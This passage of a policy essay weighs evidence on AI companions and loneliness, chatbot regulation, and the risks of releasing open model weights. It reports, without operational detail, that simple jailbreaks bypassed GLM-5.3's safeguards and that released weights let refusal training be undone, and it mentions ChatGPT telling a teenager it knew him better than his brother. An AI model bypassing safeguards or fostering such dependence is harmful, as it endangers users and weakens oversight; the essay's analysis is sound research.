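The comparison with drugs is weaker for other AI capabilities. The formula counts only harm, so any increase in use makes the total worse. But more use of an AI system may be good in itself, as when a programmer finishes more work, and a rise of 43% could then be a benefit. Harm reduction also deals with something people already do and governments have failed to stop. The argument that people will do it anyway is weaker when the activity would hardly exist without the new capability.

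The people who decide whether to deploy AI also have different powers and incentives from those who decide drug policy. Oregon could restore its penalties, but a developer cannot recall model weights that people have downloaded. However, a company that runs its own chatbot can give different versions to randomly chosen users, whereas a state can hardly apply its criminal law to a random half of its residents. The company may also earn more when people use its chatbot more, while a syringe exchange has no financial reason to want its clients to inject more often.

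## Whether AI companions relieve loneliness or deepen it

Early randomised experiments found that chatbots relieve loneliness, but two longer ones published in 2026 suggested the opposite. The results differ partly because each experiment compared the chatbot with a different alternative.

### Comfort and displacement

Besides giving comfort, a companion chatbot may let a shy person practise talking about their feelings, which could make it easier to do so with other people. But it may also displace human contact, both by taking up time and because someone who can always get sympathy from an app has less reason to call a friend.

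In their *Pre-Analysis Plan* for an experiment in France, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) add that daily talk about personal matters might make people dwell on their problems instead of solving them. A chatbot that takes the user's side in every quarrel might also make it harder to reconcile. They call the direction of the effect "theoretically ambiguous".

Suppose, with invented figures, that compared with an evening alone, an evening with a chatbot leaves someone 1 point less lonely and an evening with a friend leaves them 3 points less lonely. The chatbot then makes a person 1 point less lonely if they would have been alone, and 2 points lonelier if they would have seen a friend. If a share d of chatbot evenings replaces evenings with friends and the rest replace evenings alone, the average benefit is (1 − d) × 1 − d × 2 = 1 − 3d. The chatbot therefore reduces loneliness on average if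 d is less than a third and increases it if d is more.

Two people could therefore enjoy the same chatbot equally but be affected in opposite ways, because only one of them had friends to see. An experiment that compares the chatbot with sitting alone would measure a gain of 1 for both.

### Relief after a short conversation

The best-known evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026). People felt less lonely after a single conversation of about 15 minutes with a chatbot. This helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos.

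Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes how the researchers varied the chatbot's instructions. A deliberately useless chatbot had no effect on loneliness, a helpful but unempathetic one reduced it a little, and a friendly, empathetic one reduced it most. Feeling heard explained more of the effect than the chatbot's performance did.

The longest of these experiments lasted a week, and 922 people completed it. On four of the seven days, people were less lonely after their daily chat than the control group was, according to *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), a review published by an app company. De Freitas has since written in To Vima, a Greek newspaper, that the best companion apps "really do work".

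AI companions do relieve loneliness in the sense the researchers measured, which was how lonely people felt just after using the chatbot. This surrogate outcome shows that the comfort is real, but a week is too short to find out whether people gradually stop calling their friends, and the researchers left the long-term effect open.

### Why heavy users are lonelier

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the next large experiment, in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, covering every combination of format (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

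People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. But the researchers did not assign how long anyone used it, so lonely people may have had more reason to keep talking. The analysis adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but not for events during the month, such as a breakup, that could have made someone both lonelier and keener to chat.

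The assigned conditions provide better evidence. The first version of the paper reported that discussing personal topics left people slightly lonelier than discussing topics they chose freely, and that voice chatbots left them slightly less lonely than text chatbots. Those estimates adjusted for daily use, which the conditions had changed, so the adjustment may have distorted the comparison. A later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, found no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

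Average loneliness fell a little over the month across all nine groups, and so did socialising. Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment could compare kinds of chatbot use but could not show whether the chatbot or the time of year caused these declines.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that after a month of personal conversations with AI, people's preference for discussing personal issues with a human had dropped by 10.3%, while their preference for discussing them with AI had risen by 11.6%. Impersonal conversations changed these preferences very little. This is consistent with AI displacing human contact, although people's stated preferences may not match what they do.

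Studies that follow people over time have not settled whether chatbot use makes people lonelier or lonelier people turn to chatbots. The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults from four English-speaking countries for a year (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). When people used social chatbots more, they later felt more emotionally isolated. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn called the analyses exploratory and urged caution.

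AI companions could be both relieving loneliness and deepening it. In a January 2026 survey, the French research centre CRÉDOC (2026) found that 23% of people under 40 had used AI as a psychological support, friend or lover. Such use was associated with distress and loneliness, as one would expect if lonely people seek companions out.

### A chatbot, a stranger and a journal

A smaller experiment by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues compared texting a chatbot with texting a real person. They assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Some texted another first-year student they did not know, others texted "Sam", a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

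Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Talking to Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did, although students reported less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing. An experiment with only immediate measurements would miss this difference between mood and loneliness.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to show care in return when texting a person. Li thinks people may need to give support as well as receive it. After the experiment, the students with a human partner were the most likely to continue.

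PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* qualifies the result by noting that the human pairs had first met in person, which gave them more to build on than text messages, and that the students weren't very lonely at the start, which left the chatbot little to improve. The experiment also showed no sign that Sam made anyone lonelier. Dunn, the study's senior author, said companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly.

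### Adding AI to people's lives and taking it away

The experiment in France came closest to testing what happens when ordinary adults start confiding in a chatbot. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the number of participants as 12,365.

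The people assigned to talk to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the others. They ate dinner alone more often and saw less of friends and family, although they found the conversations pleasant. The dinners are useful evidence because people can count meals more reliably than they can rate their feelings.

With roughly 6,200 people in each group, the experiment could detect a very small effect, so the direction of the effect is better established than its importance. The control group was also free to use AI, so the result measures the effect of the extra personal conversations rather than of AI use in general.

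*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment that paid 625 Americans to stop using AI assistants. All of them had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A random half had to stop for two weeks and the others for only one day, and a browser extension blocked the assistants' sites.

The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about 4% of the population. They also met more people face to face and felt better supported, but didn't work noticeably more or less. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. That may be a lasting effect of two weeks without AI, but the two-week group also said they were still using it less.

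About 84% of these people said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. Loneliness can therefore rise even among people who are mostly not looking for company, because a chatbot answers questions that would otherwise have started a conversation with another person.

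The estimate is uncertain. Its margin of error runs from about 0.01 to 0.19, and Zhao and colleagues had chosen the sample size to detect an effect of 0.3. Participants knew which group they were in, so those paid $80 to give up AI may have made a special effort to socialise, or to say that they had. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the difference would look too large. A separate analysis that adjusted for the uneven dropout gave similar results, but the adjustment works only if the information collected about participants explains who left.

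Still, the two experiments support each other. Adding personal conversations with AI made people lonelier in France, and removing AI made people less lonely in America. People's tendency to report feeling better after taking part in a study could explain the American result, but it would have lowered reported loneliness in France.

### What each comparison answers

The randomised experiments leave less to disagree about once their comparisons are side by side.

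| Experiment | Participants | Length | Compared with | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 922 in the longest study | One week | A control condition | Lower just after a chat on four of seven days |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | Four weeks | Other kinds of chatbot use | No significant difference |
| Li and colleagues | 296 students | Two weeks | A human partner or a journal | Worse than a partner, no better than a journal |
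| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 adults | Four weeks | Usual life | Higher with daily personal conversations |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users | Two weeks | Life with almost no interruption to AI use | Lower without AI |

For someone alone at two in the morning, the alternative to a chatbot may be no company at all. Data & Society's *All the Lonely People*, a study based on diaries and interviews, found that some users would prefer a close friend or a therapist but feel they can get neither. For these users, the relevant question is whether a chatbot is better than nothing. The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues test this, but they end too soon to answer it fully.

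A university with a small budget faces a different choice, between giving students a chatbot and pairing them with one another. Li's experiment is directly relevant to that choice and favours pairing. A regulator usually can't choose what people will do instead of using a chatbot, so the relevant comparison is with their usual lives. Of the three comparisons in the invented example, only this one includes d, the share of chatbot evenings that replace evenings with friends.

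None of the experiments randomly offered people a commercial companion app that they were free to decline. The French participants were assigned to talk to AI, and the Perry Preschool example showed that assigned use can have a different effect from an offer. If people who choose companions tend to have no one else to talk to, the offer could help on average even though the assignment did harm. The offer could also do more harm than the assignment if it mainly attracts people who are already withdrawing from their friends.

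### Who gains and who loses

Most studies of people who choose to use companion apps are observational. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Only 11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner".

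Overall, people who used the service more intensively had higher well-being. But those who used it mainly for companionship had well-being roughly half a standard deviation lower, and the gap was wider among those who used it intensively or disclosed more about themselves. Users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to want companionship, so they may have been unhappier before they started using the service.

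Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* presents the results as a warning about people with small social networks. The paper itself is more cautious, reporting that these people had lower well-being but finding no evidence that companionship use made this gap larger or smaller. The survey therefore doesn't show that companions harm isolated people most, or that they make up for a lack of friends.

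In *Living with AI Companions*, the same group (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users again about a year after a first survey. People who were more engaged with their chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. However, only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered again. The second survey also measured chatbot use and human contact at the same time, so people may have turned to the chatbot after losing contact with friends. The estimated link between chatbot engagement and well-being through reduced contact was very small, about 0.02 standard deviations.

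Isolated people have the most to gain if a chatbot fills time they would otherwise spend alone, and some evidence suggests they benefit. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, people in De Freitas's experiments who had been lonelier beforehand felt less lonely after using the companion. But Moen describes a study of 1,200 Chinese students in which those who felt supported by chatbots were less lonely at the next survey if they already had strong support from people. Students with little human support, whom companions are supposed to help, got no significant benefit.

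AI companions may affect older people differently, because many have few visitors for a chatbot to displace. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported a decline in loneliness. The decline alone is weak evidence, because people often join such programmes when they are loneliest and would have felt somewhat better later anyway. If there were more applicants than places, a lottery would provide a comparison group without reducing the number of people admitted.

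Stronger evidence supports Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College designed to treat mental illness. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues gave it to about half of 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The others went on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores among participants with depression had fallen by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale with Therabot and by 2.6 points without it.

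This large difference shows that regular conversations with a chatbot can help people for at least a few weeks. But the trial measured symptoms of illness rather than loneliness, and it compared Therabot with no treatment, so it doesn't show how Therabot compares with a human therapist. Staff also monitored the conversations for signs of danger. A companion app that earns more when people stay longer is built for a different purpose, so results for one product can't be assumed to hold for the other.

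### For whom the sign is known

The evidence now suggests that an average adult who starts having daily personal conversations with a general-purpose chatbot will be lonelier over the first month than they would otherwise have been. The French experiment is large and preregistered, and the American one found an effect in the same direction. Someone who thought harm and benefit equally likely at the start of 2025 should now think harm considerably more likely. It would take a well-run experiment of similar size with the opposite result to return them to even odds.

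The judgement covers only loneliness and closely related outcomes, and chatbots have other effects. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in emotional state or general well-being, and they did not suggest that people should give up AI, since it also helps them with work. A person may reasonably accept slightly more loneliness for other benefits. The evidence also does not show what happens after a year, when people might tire of the chatbot or lose touch with more friends.

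Much less is known about minors. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which roughly three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, but the participants in the experiments were adults and university students. Teenagers are still learning how to make friends, so companions could affect them more, both by letting them practise social skills and by displacing time with other people. Applying the adult result to 14-year-olds would be a guess, though a more careful one than assuming no effect.

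People in crisis are even harder to study. After 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide, his family told the US Senate about his months of conversations with ChatGPT. Shi and colleagues quote messages in which it presented itself as knowing him better than his brother did. By contrast, in a 2024 survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026), which studied social media posts and interviews, found signs of emotional support but also more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

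Researchers can't settle this with average loneliness scores. Even if they had looked for suicide attempts among the roughly 6,200 French participants assigned to AI and found none, AI could still have caused attempts at a rate of about 1 in 2,000. It could also have prevented just as many.

### Disclosure and crisis protocols

California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, lets companies offer companion chatbots without first proving that they help. A company must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and it must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to crisis services. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they made crisis referrals.

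This approach combines release by default with precaution against catastrophe. The crisis protocol is easy to defend under almost any of the decision rules, because it has little downside and may prevent a death whether or not companions are good for the average user. It is a form of harm reduction, and it seems unlikely to attract so many extra users that total harm increases.

The disclosure rule probably has less effect, because participants in Data & Society's study already knew their chatbot wasn't real and valued the conversations anyway. Reminding them wouldn't restore any time with friends that the chatbot had replaced.

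Shi and colleagues object that the law deals with single conversations, while the main risk is a gradual change in whom people turn to. They want the law to clearly cover general-purpose assistants and to require a notice when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support. They would also limit how much a chatbot remembers between emotional conversations. Zhao's results support the wider coverage but cast doubt on the notice, because people who mainly ask about work and recipes would seldom see it.

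They also propose independent audits of whether heavy emotional use goes along with falling human contact. Such an audit would have the same problem as the comparison of heavy and light users in Fang's experiment. It could find a strong correlation every year without showing whether chatbot use causes loneliness or results from it.

### Bans for some uses

Other rules put the burden of proof on the developer. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban protects people who might rely on an untested chatbot during a serious illness, but it would also exclude a product like Therabot operating on its own, however well it did in trials. A rule that allowed products with good trial results would keep most of the protection and give developers a reason to run trials.

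On the day he signed SB 243, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill that would have allowed companion chatbots for minors only if they were not foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or posing several other dangers. Newsom feared that this would amount to a total ban. He was probably right, because no developer can show that a chatbot that writes its own sentences is incapable of writing a particular kind. Supporters of the bill could answer that this is a reason to keep such chatbots away from children.

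Character.AI introduced its own ban in November 2025, when it stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended conversations. Both the bill and the company's ban restrict use while the effect is unknown. This caution is more reasonable for minors than for adults, because the possible harm includes deaths and a lasting effect on how someone learns to make friends. But many teenagers already use companions, and nobody has measured the effect of a ban on them. Some will turn to general-purpose chatbots, and some will lose their only confidant.

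A ban can at least produce evidence if somebody plans to collect it. A strict age limit of 18 separates 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds who are otherwise much alike. Researchers could compare how loneliness changed in the two groups after the rule took effect, as long as the company enforced it and the younger group did not move to another app.

### Recalls

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has published a proposal for recalls of AI companions. The power to recall a product fits the view that one should deploy it, learn from its use and withdraw it if it proves harmful. This power makes early release more attractive, just as the ability to withdraw did in the ten-period example, where deploying at once was worth 28 and waiting was worth 27.

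That calculation assumed that withdrawal causes no loss, which is doubtful for a product people grow attached to. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Suppose withdrawal causes a loss of c. If there is a 50% chance of having to withdraw, deploying at once is worth 28 − c/2, so waiting is better if c is more than 2, which is only half the loss from one period of a harmful deployment.

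A recall could be less painful if it removed only one feature, such as messages asking people not to leave. The regulator would still need to know when to order it. A death can reveal a fault in how a chatbot handles a crisis, as a crash can reveal a faulty brake. But an increase in loneliness of 0.1 standard deviations produces no such event, and complaints and satisfaction ratings will not reveal it if users enjoy the conversations as much as the French participants did.

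Companies could produce the missing evidence by running an experiment with adults who agree to take part. For a randomly chosen half, they could limit the companion's memory or have it suggest calling a friend. They could then survey both halves for a year about loneliness and meals with other people. SB 243 requires a count of crisis referrals, but it doesn't require such an experiment.

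## Whether releasing model weights does more good than harm

A company that runs a companion app on its own servers can give a feature to half its users, compare them with the rest, and switch the feature off if it does harm. A developer that publishes a model's weights can do none of this, because it can't control who copies them or get the copies back. It also has no record of who runs the model or what they use it for.

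Releasing a model's weights is a poor way to learn about its effects. In Gans's model, a company that learns from use but can't withdraw a capability often does best to start with part of the population. Published weights can't be limited this way, and the developer can't see much of their use. A developer that waits can still publish later, so waiting has an option value, but if publishing would have done good, people go without the benefits in the meantime.

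### The case for publishing

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several benefits of open weights. People can run a model on their own computers, so a hospital could use one without sending patient records to an AI company. They can adapt it to a particular task and pay only for computing power. The provider can't change or discontinue it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

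Another argument for releasing weights is that it increases competition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a general index and cost 60% as much. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, also describes a Māori broadcaster that builds its own speech models and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on phones without a signal.

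Open weights also make it harder for a few companies or one government to control who can use AI. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026, people around the world lost access to two models without having any say. No government could have taken away a model they had already downloaded. This may be the strongest argument for publishing weights, because closed access can't provide the same protection, however cheap or well run it is.

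The case is weaker for some of the other benefits. The cassava model is small enough to run on a phone and is of little use to a hacker, so a government could restrict the most capable general models and leave projects like it alone. Open weights also give researchers less than the name suggests, since none of the 16 notable releases Mozilla checked included all the training data information that the usual definition of open source requires.

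### The case against

A developer that keeps its model closed can monitor use, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently gives up these options by publishing the weights. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

The Fable 5 dispute shows why the difference matters. Anthropic responded to the Amazon report by adding a filter to the model. If it had published the weights, it could have released a better version, but anyone could have kept the old one.

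Some open models have had few working safeguards from the start. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, can build complete software exploits on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never worked on the safeguarded Claude models tested. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but others have found similar weaknesses. GLM-5.2, the previous version, refused none of the hacking and sensitive biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

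### Marginal risk from 2024 to 2026

Kapoor and colleagues designed their 2024 framework to account for what people could do without the model, which a list of dangers leaves out. An analyst describes a specific threat, then assesses how serious it would be without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

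Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from AI that finds software flaws to be low at the time, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because open image models had made these images much easier to produce and the available defences were weak.

The US government used the same idea in July 2024. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that there was too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds for action, and be ready to respond. Release remained the default in the meantime. But if officials find that a published model does harm, they can restrict only later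 models, so the policy works best if danger grows gradually from one model to the next.

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure the danger of doing so. Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company made the larger model as capable as they could in biology and hacking, and reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The modified model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger level in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open models, but it wasn't a substantial advance on the best of them.

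The comparison with open models is more useful than the one with o3, because people who wanted to misuse o3 had to get past OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring. Such a test is much better evidence than the model's behaviour with its safeguards in place. However, it covers only the methods OpenAI tried, and others can keep looking for better ones for as long as the weights exist.

By 2026 the 2024 judgement about hacking was out of date. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, though significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. By September GLM-5.3 was out, and Fasano and colleagues compared its ability to build exploits to that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and kept from the general public.

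Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would not have bound Chinese developers, who made the strongest open models. It would have removed the American alternatives and left Z.ai's GLM-5.3 online.

### How much a release brings forward

If someone else will publish an equally good model in three months, publishing now gives people only three extra months with a model that good, so most of the harm and benefit would have come anyway.

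How far open models trail closed ones is one clue to how long the wait would be. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, with a score of 337. A closed model had reached that score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

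Open models trail the best closed models by more in hacking than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the open model GLM-5.3 matched the hacking scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap in general ability at four months for the first part of 2026.

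| Estimate | Ability | Gap between open and closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days, or 177 for the best American open model |

The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. Developers may train their models, on purpose or by accident, on questions like the public ones, so the true gap may be longer than the one measured on public tests.

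Suppose one period in the running example is a year, so a release is worth +6 or −4 per year. If it comes three months before an equal open model, its marginal effect is +1.5 or −1. The gain and the loss are both a quarter as large, so the break-even probability is still 40%.

The possible gain and loss might not shrink equally, though. If current gaps held, publishing the weights of the best closed model would make its general ability openly available about three months sooner and its hacking ability up to seven months sooner. If all the possible gain comes from general use and all the possible loss from hacking, the gain is 6 × 3/12 = 1.5 and the loss is 4 × 7/12, or about 2.3, which raises the break-even probability to 61%. This figure is only an illustration, because the estimates come from different tests and dates, but it suggests that a short gap in general ability is a poor reason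 to be relaxed about publishing a model that is unusually good at hacking.

A rival's release also reduces the value of waiting. In the ten-period example, waiting was worth 27 and irreversible deployment 10, because research could prevent nine periods of harm. If a rival will publish an equal model after the first period whatever the research finds, waiting can prevent harm only in the first period, and the results arrive too late to guide that choice. A company that puts the chance of a good effect at 50% should then publish at once, for an expected gain of 1.

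Some releases make almost no new capability available. When Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for almost four weeks and had a higher general score. Criminals are unlikely to care which country a model comes from, but some American organisations refuse to use Chinese models such as Kimi. Ergo may therefore have added more benefit than harm, as long as it isn't better than Kimi and GLM-5.3 at something dangerous. We can't determine that from a general score.

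### Why a few months can still matter

AISI calls the gap between closed and open models a preparation time, because defenders who can use the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model can find 700 serious flaws and that defenders fix 100 a month. They will have fixed them all if an equally capable open model appears after seven months, but 300 flaws will still be exposed if it appears after four.

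Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that there was little point in debating access to one closed model while open-weight models were catching up. This is right about the long run, but defenders can do useful work in the months before open-weight models catch up. AISI found that these models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by six to ten months for most of 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed, which leaves less time for that work.

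A release may also lead rivals to release their own models sooner. They can learn from the published weights, and a company that has lost customers to a free model may publish one of its own. If other models do come sooner, the release's marginal effect is larger than the gap between releases suggests.

Small effects can also add up. If each of twelve releases raises some harm by 5% over the previous one, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the releases together raise the harm by about 80%. A regulator who compares each release only with the previous one would never see a reason to stop. Also comparing each release with the level of harm on a fixed date would solve this problem, though it would not show which of the twelve developers should have withheld their model.

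### What attackers use

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the attackers combined automated hacking software, much of it designed for testing a company's own defences, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on a company's servers.

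This is good evidence that criminals use open models, and some evidence that the models are useful to them. It doesn't show how many of the attacks would have happened without the models. The NCSC didn't say how many attackers used open models and how many bought access from resellers, and some of those who used open models would presumably have bought access if they had to. The timing of the rise fits the availability of GLM-5.3 by mid-September, but it also fits the spread of the hacking software.

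Price may matter as much as ability. AISI estimated that one long test of hacking ability cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open models. DeepSeek's model did not get as far in the test, but an attacker could run it about seventy times for the price of one Claude run, so its lower ability may not deter them.

The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. According to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC describes the software as offering "no new capability" but making attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper to run. The attacks are also noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily for now.

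According to Johnson, Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said at a hacking conference in November that older models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome, had worked well enough for many attackers. Holding back new weights would not have prevented those attacks, because the older models were already out. Their developers can no longer reverse those releases, which still have effects today.

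New open models can do things older ones couldn't. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. That is a much larger marginal effect than a faster search for forgotten passwords, although the evidence comes from researchers' tests, not observed crimes.

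### Which weights to publish

The evidence supports publishing a model that is weaker than existing open ones, provided the developer has also tested its hacking and biology capabilities with the safeguards removed. The release is likely to add little harm, and it may still help people who need a model that is cheaper, smaller or from a supplier they trust.

If a model would clearly advance what anyone can do with open weights in those two areas, there is a good case for delaying the release of its weights. The developer can sell access in the meantime, which gives most users most of the benefit, and release the weights once other open models are nearly as capable. Running the model on its own servers also lets the developer expand access in stages, which isn't possible once the weights are public. It could then learn whether the model helps ordinary users and where it fails, though not what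 people would do with a copy that had no safeguards.

Delaying release imposes a loss on people who need privacy or independence from the company, who have the strongest claim to open weights. Delay also works only as long as nobody else publishes an equally capable model.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five developers each have an equally capable model, and publishing any of these models would do harm. All five developers want to do what is best for the world, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that release would do good. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one publishes its model. With 20 developers, that chance is 88%.

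*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013 working paper, revised for publication in 2016) named the problem. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. The average of many independent estimates tends to be close to the truth, but the highest one tends to be too high, and when anyone can act alone, the person with the highest estimate determines whether the action is taken.

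Their historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so and hadn't. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Like rabbits, model weights multiply easily and are hard to recall once released.

The unilateralist's curse can occur without selfishness or bias, but either would make it worse. A developer that expects publicity or customers from a release might have a 30% chance of misjudging a harmful release as beneficial. If five such developers err independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 83%. But developers who use the same tests and read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, the chance would be no higher with twenty developers than with one.

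### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that someone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They call this the principle of conformity and describe three ways to follow it.

The simplest approach is for everyone to share their evidence and reasoning. Developers could show one another their safety test results before any of them releases model weights. But people often still disagree after a full discussion, and details of how a model could help someone build a weapon may be dangerous to share.

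A developer can also adjust its own judgement without consulting the others. Its decision matters most if all the others hold back, since otherwise someone else will release an equally capable model anyway. It should therefore judge the likely effect as if it knew that the others had all considered release and decided against it. Suppose good and bad effects are initially equally likely, and each of five developers makes an independent judgement that is right 90% of the time. A developer who judges release to be good puts the chance of a good effect at 90%. If the other four have judged it to be bad, the chance falls to 1 in 730, far below the break-even point.

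In practice, a company's decision not to release its weights is weaker evidence about the effects of release than this suggests, because many companies keep their weights secret to earn money from selling access. If the other four hold back for that reason, their decisions are no evidence of harm, and the fifth should keep its original estimate. It should adjust that estimate only if others have held back because they were worried about harm.

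The third way is to let somebody else decide while keeping one's own opinion. Bostrom and colleagues show that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, because the most optimistic person would no longer have an advantage. They prefer deferring to existing laws and institutions, provided that the curse would disappear if everyone did so. As of December 2026, no institution meets that condition for open weights. The US government has no authority over Z.ai, and a Chinese company could publish an equally capable model even if an American developer followed every domestic rule.

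### Replies to the principle

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society often deals with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because many later tests check for dangers. Similarly, most new businesses fail, but everyone benefits when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think are worthless.

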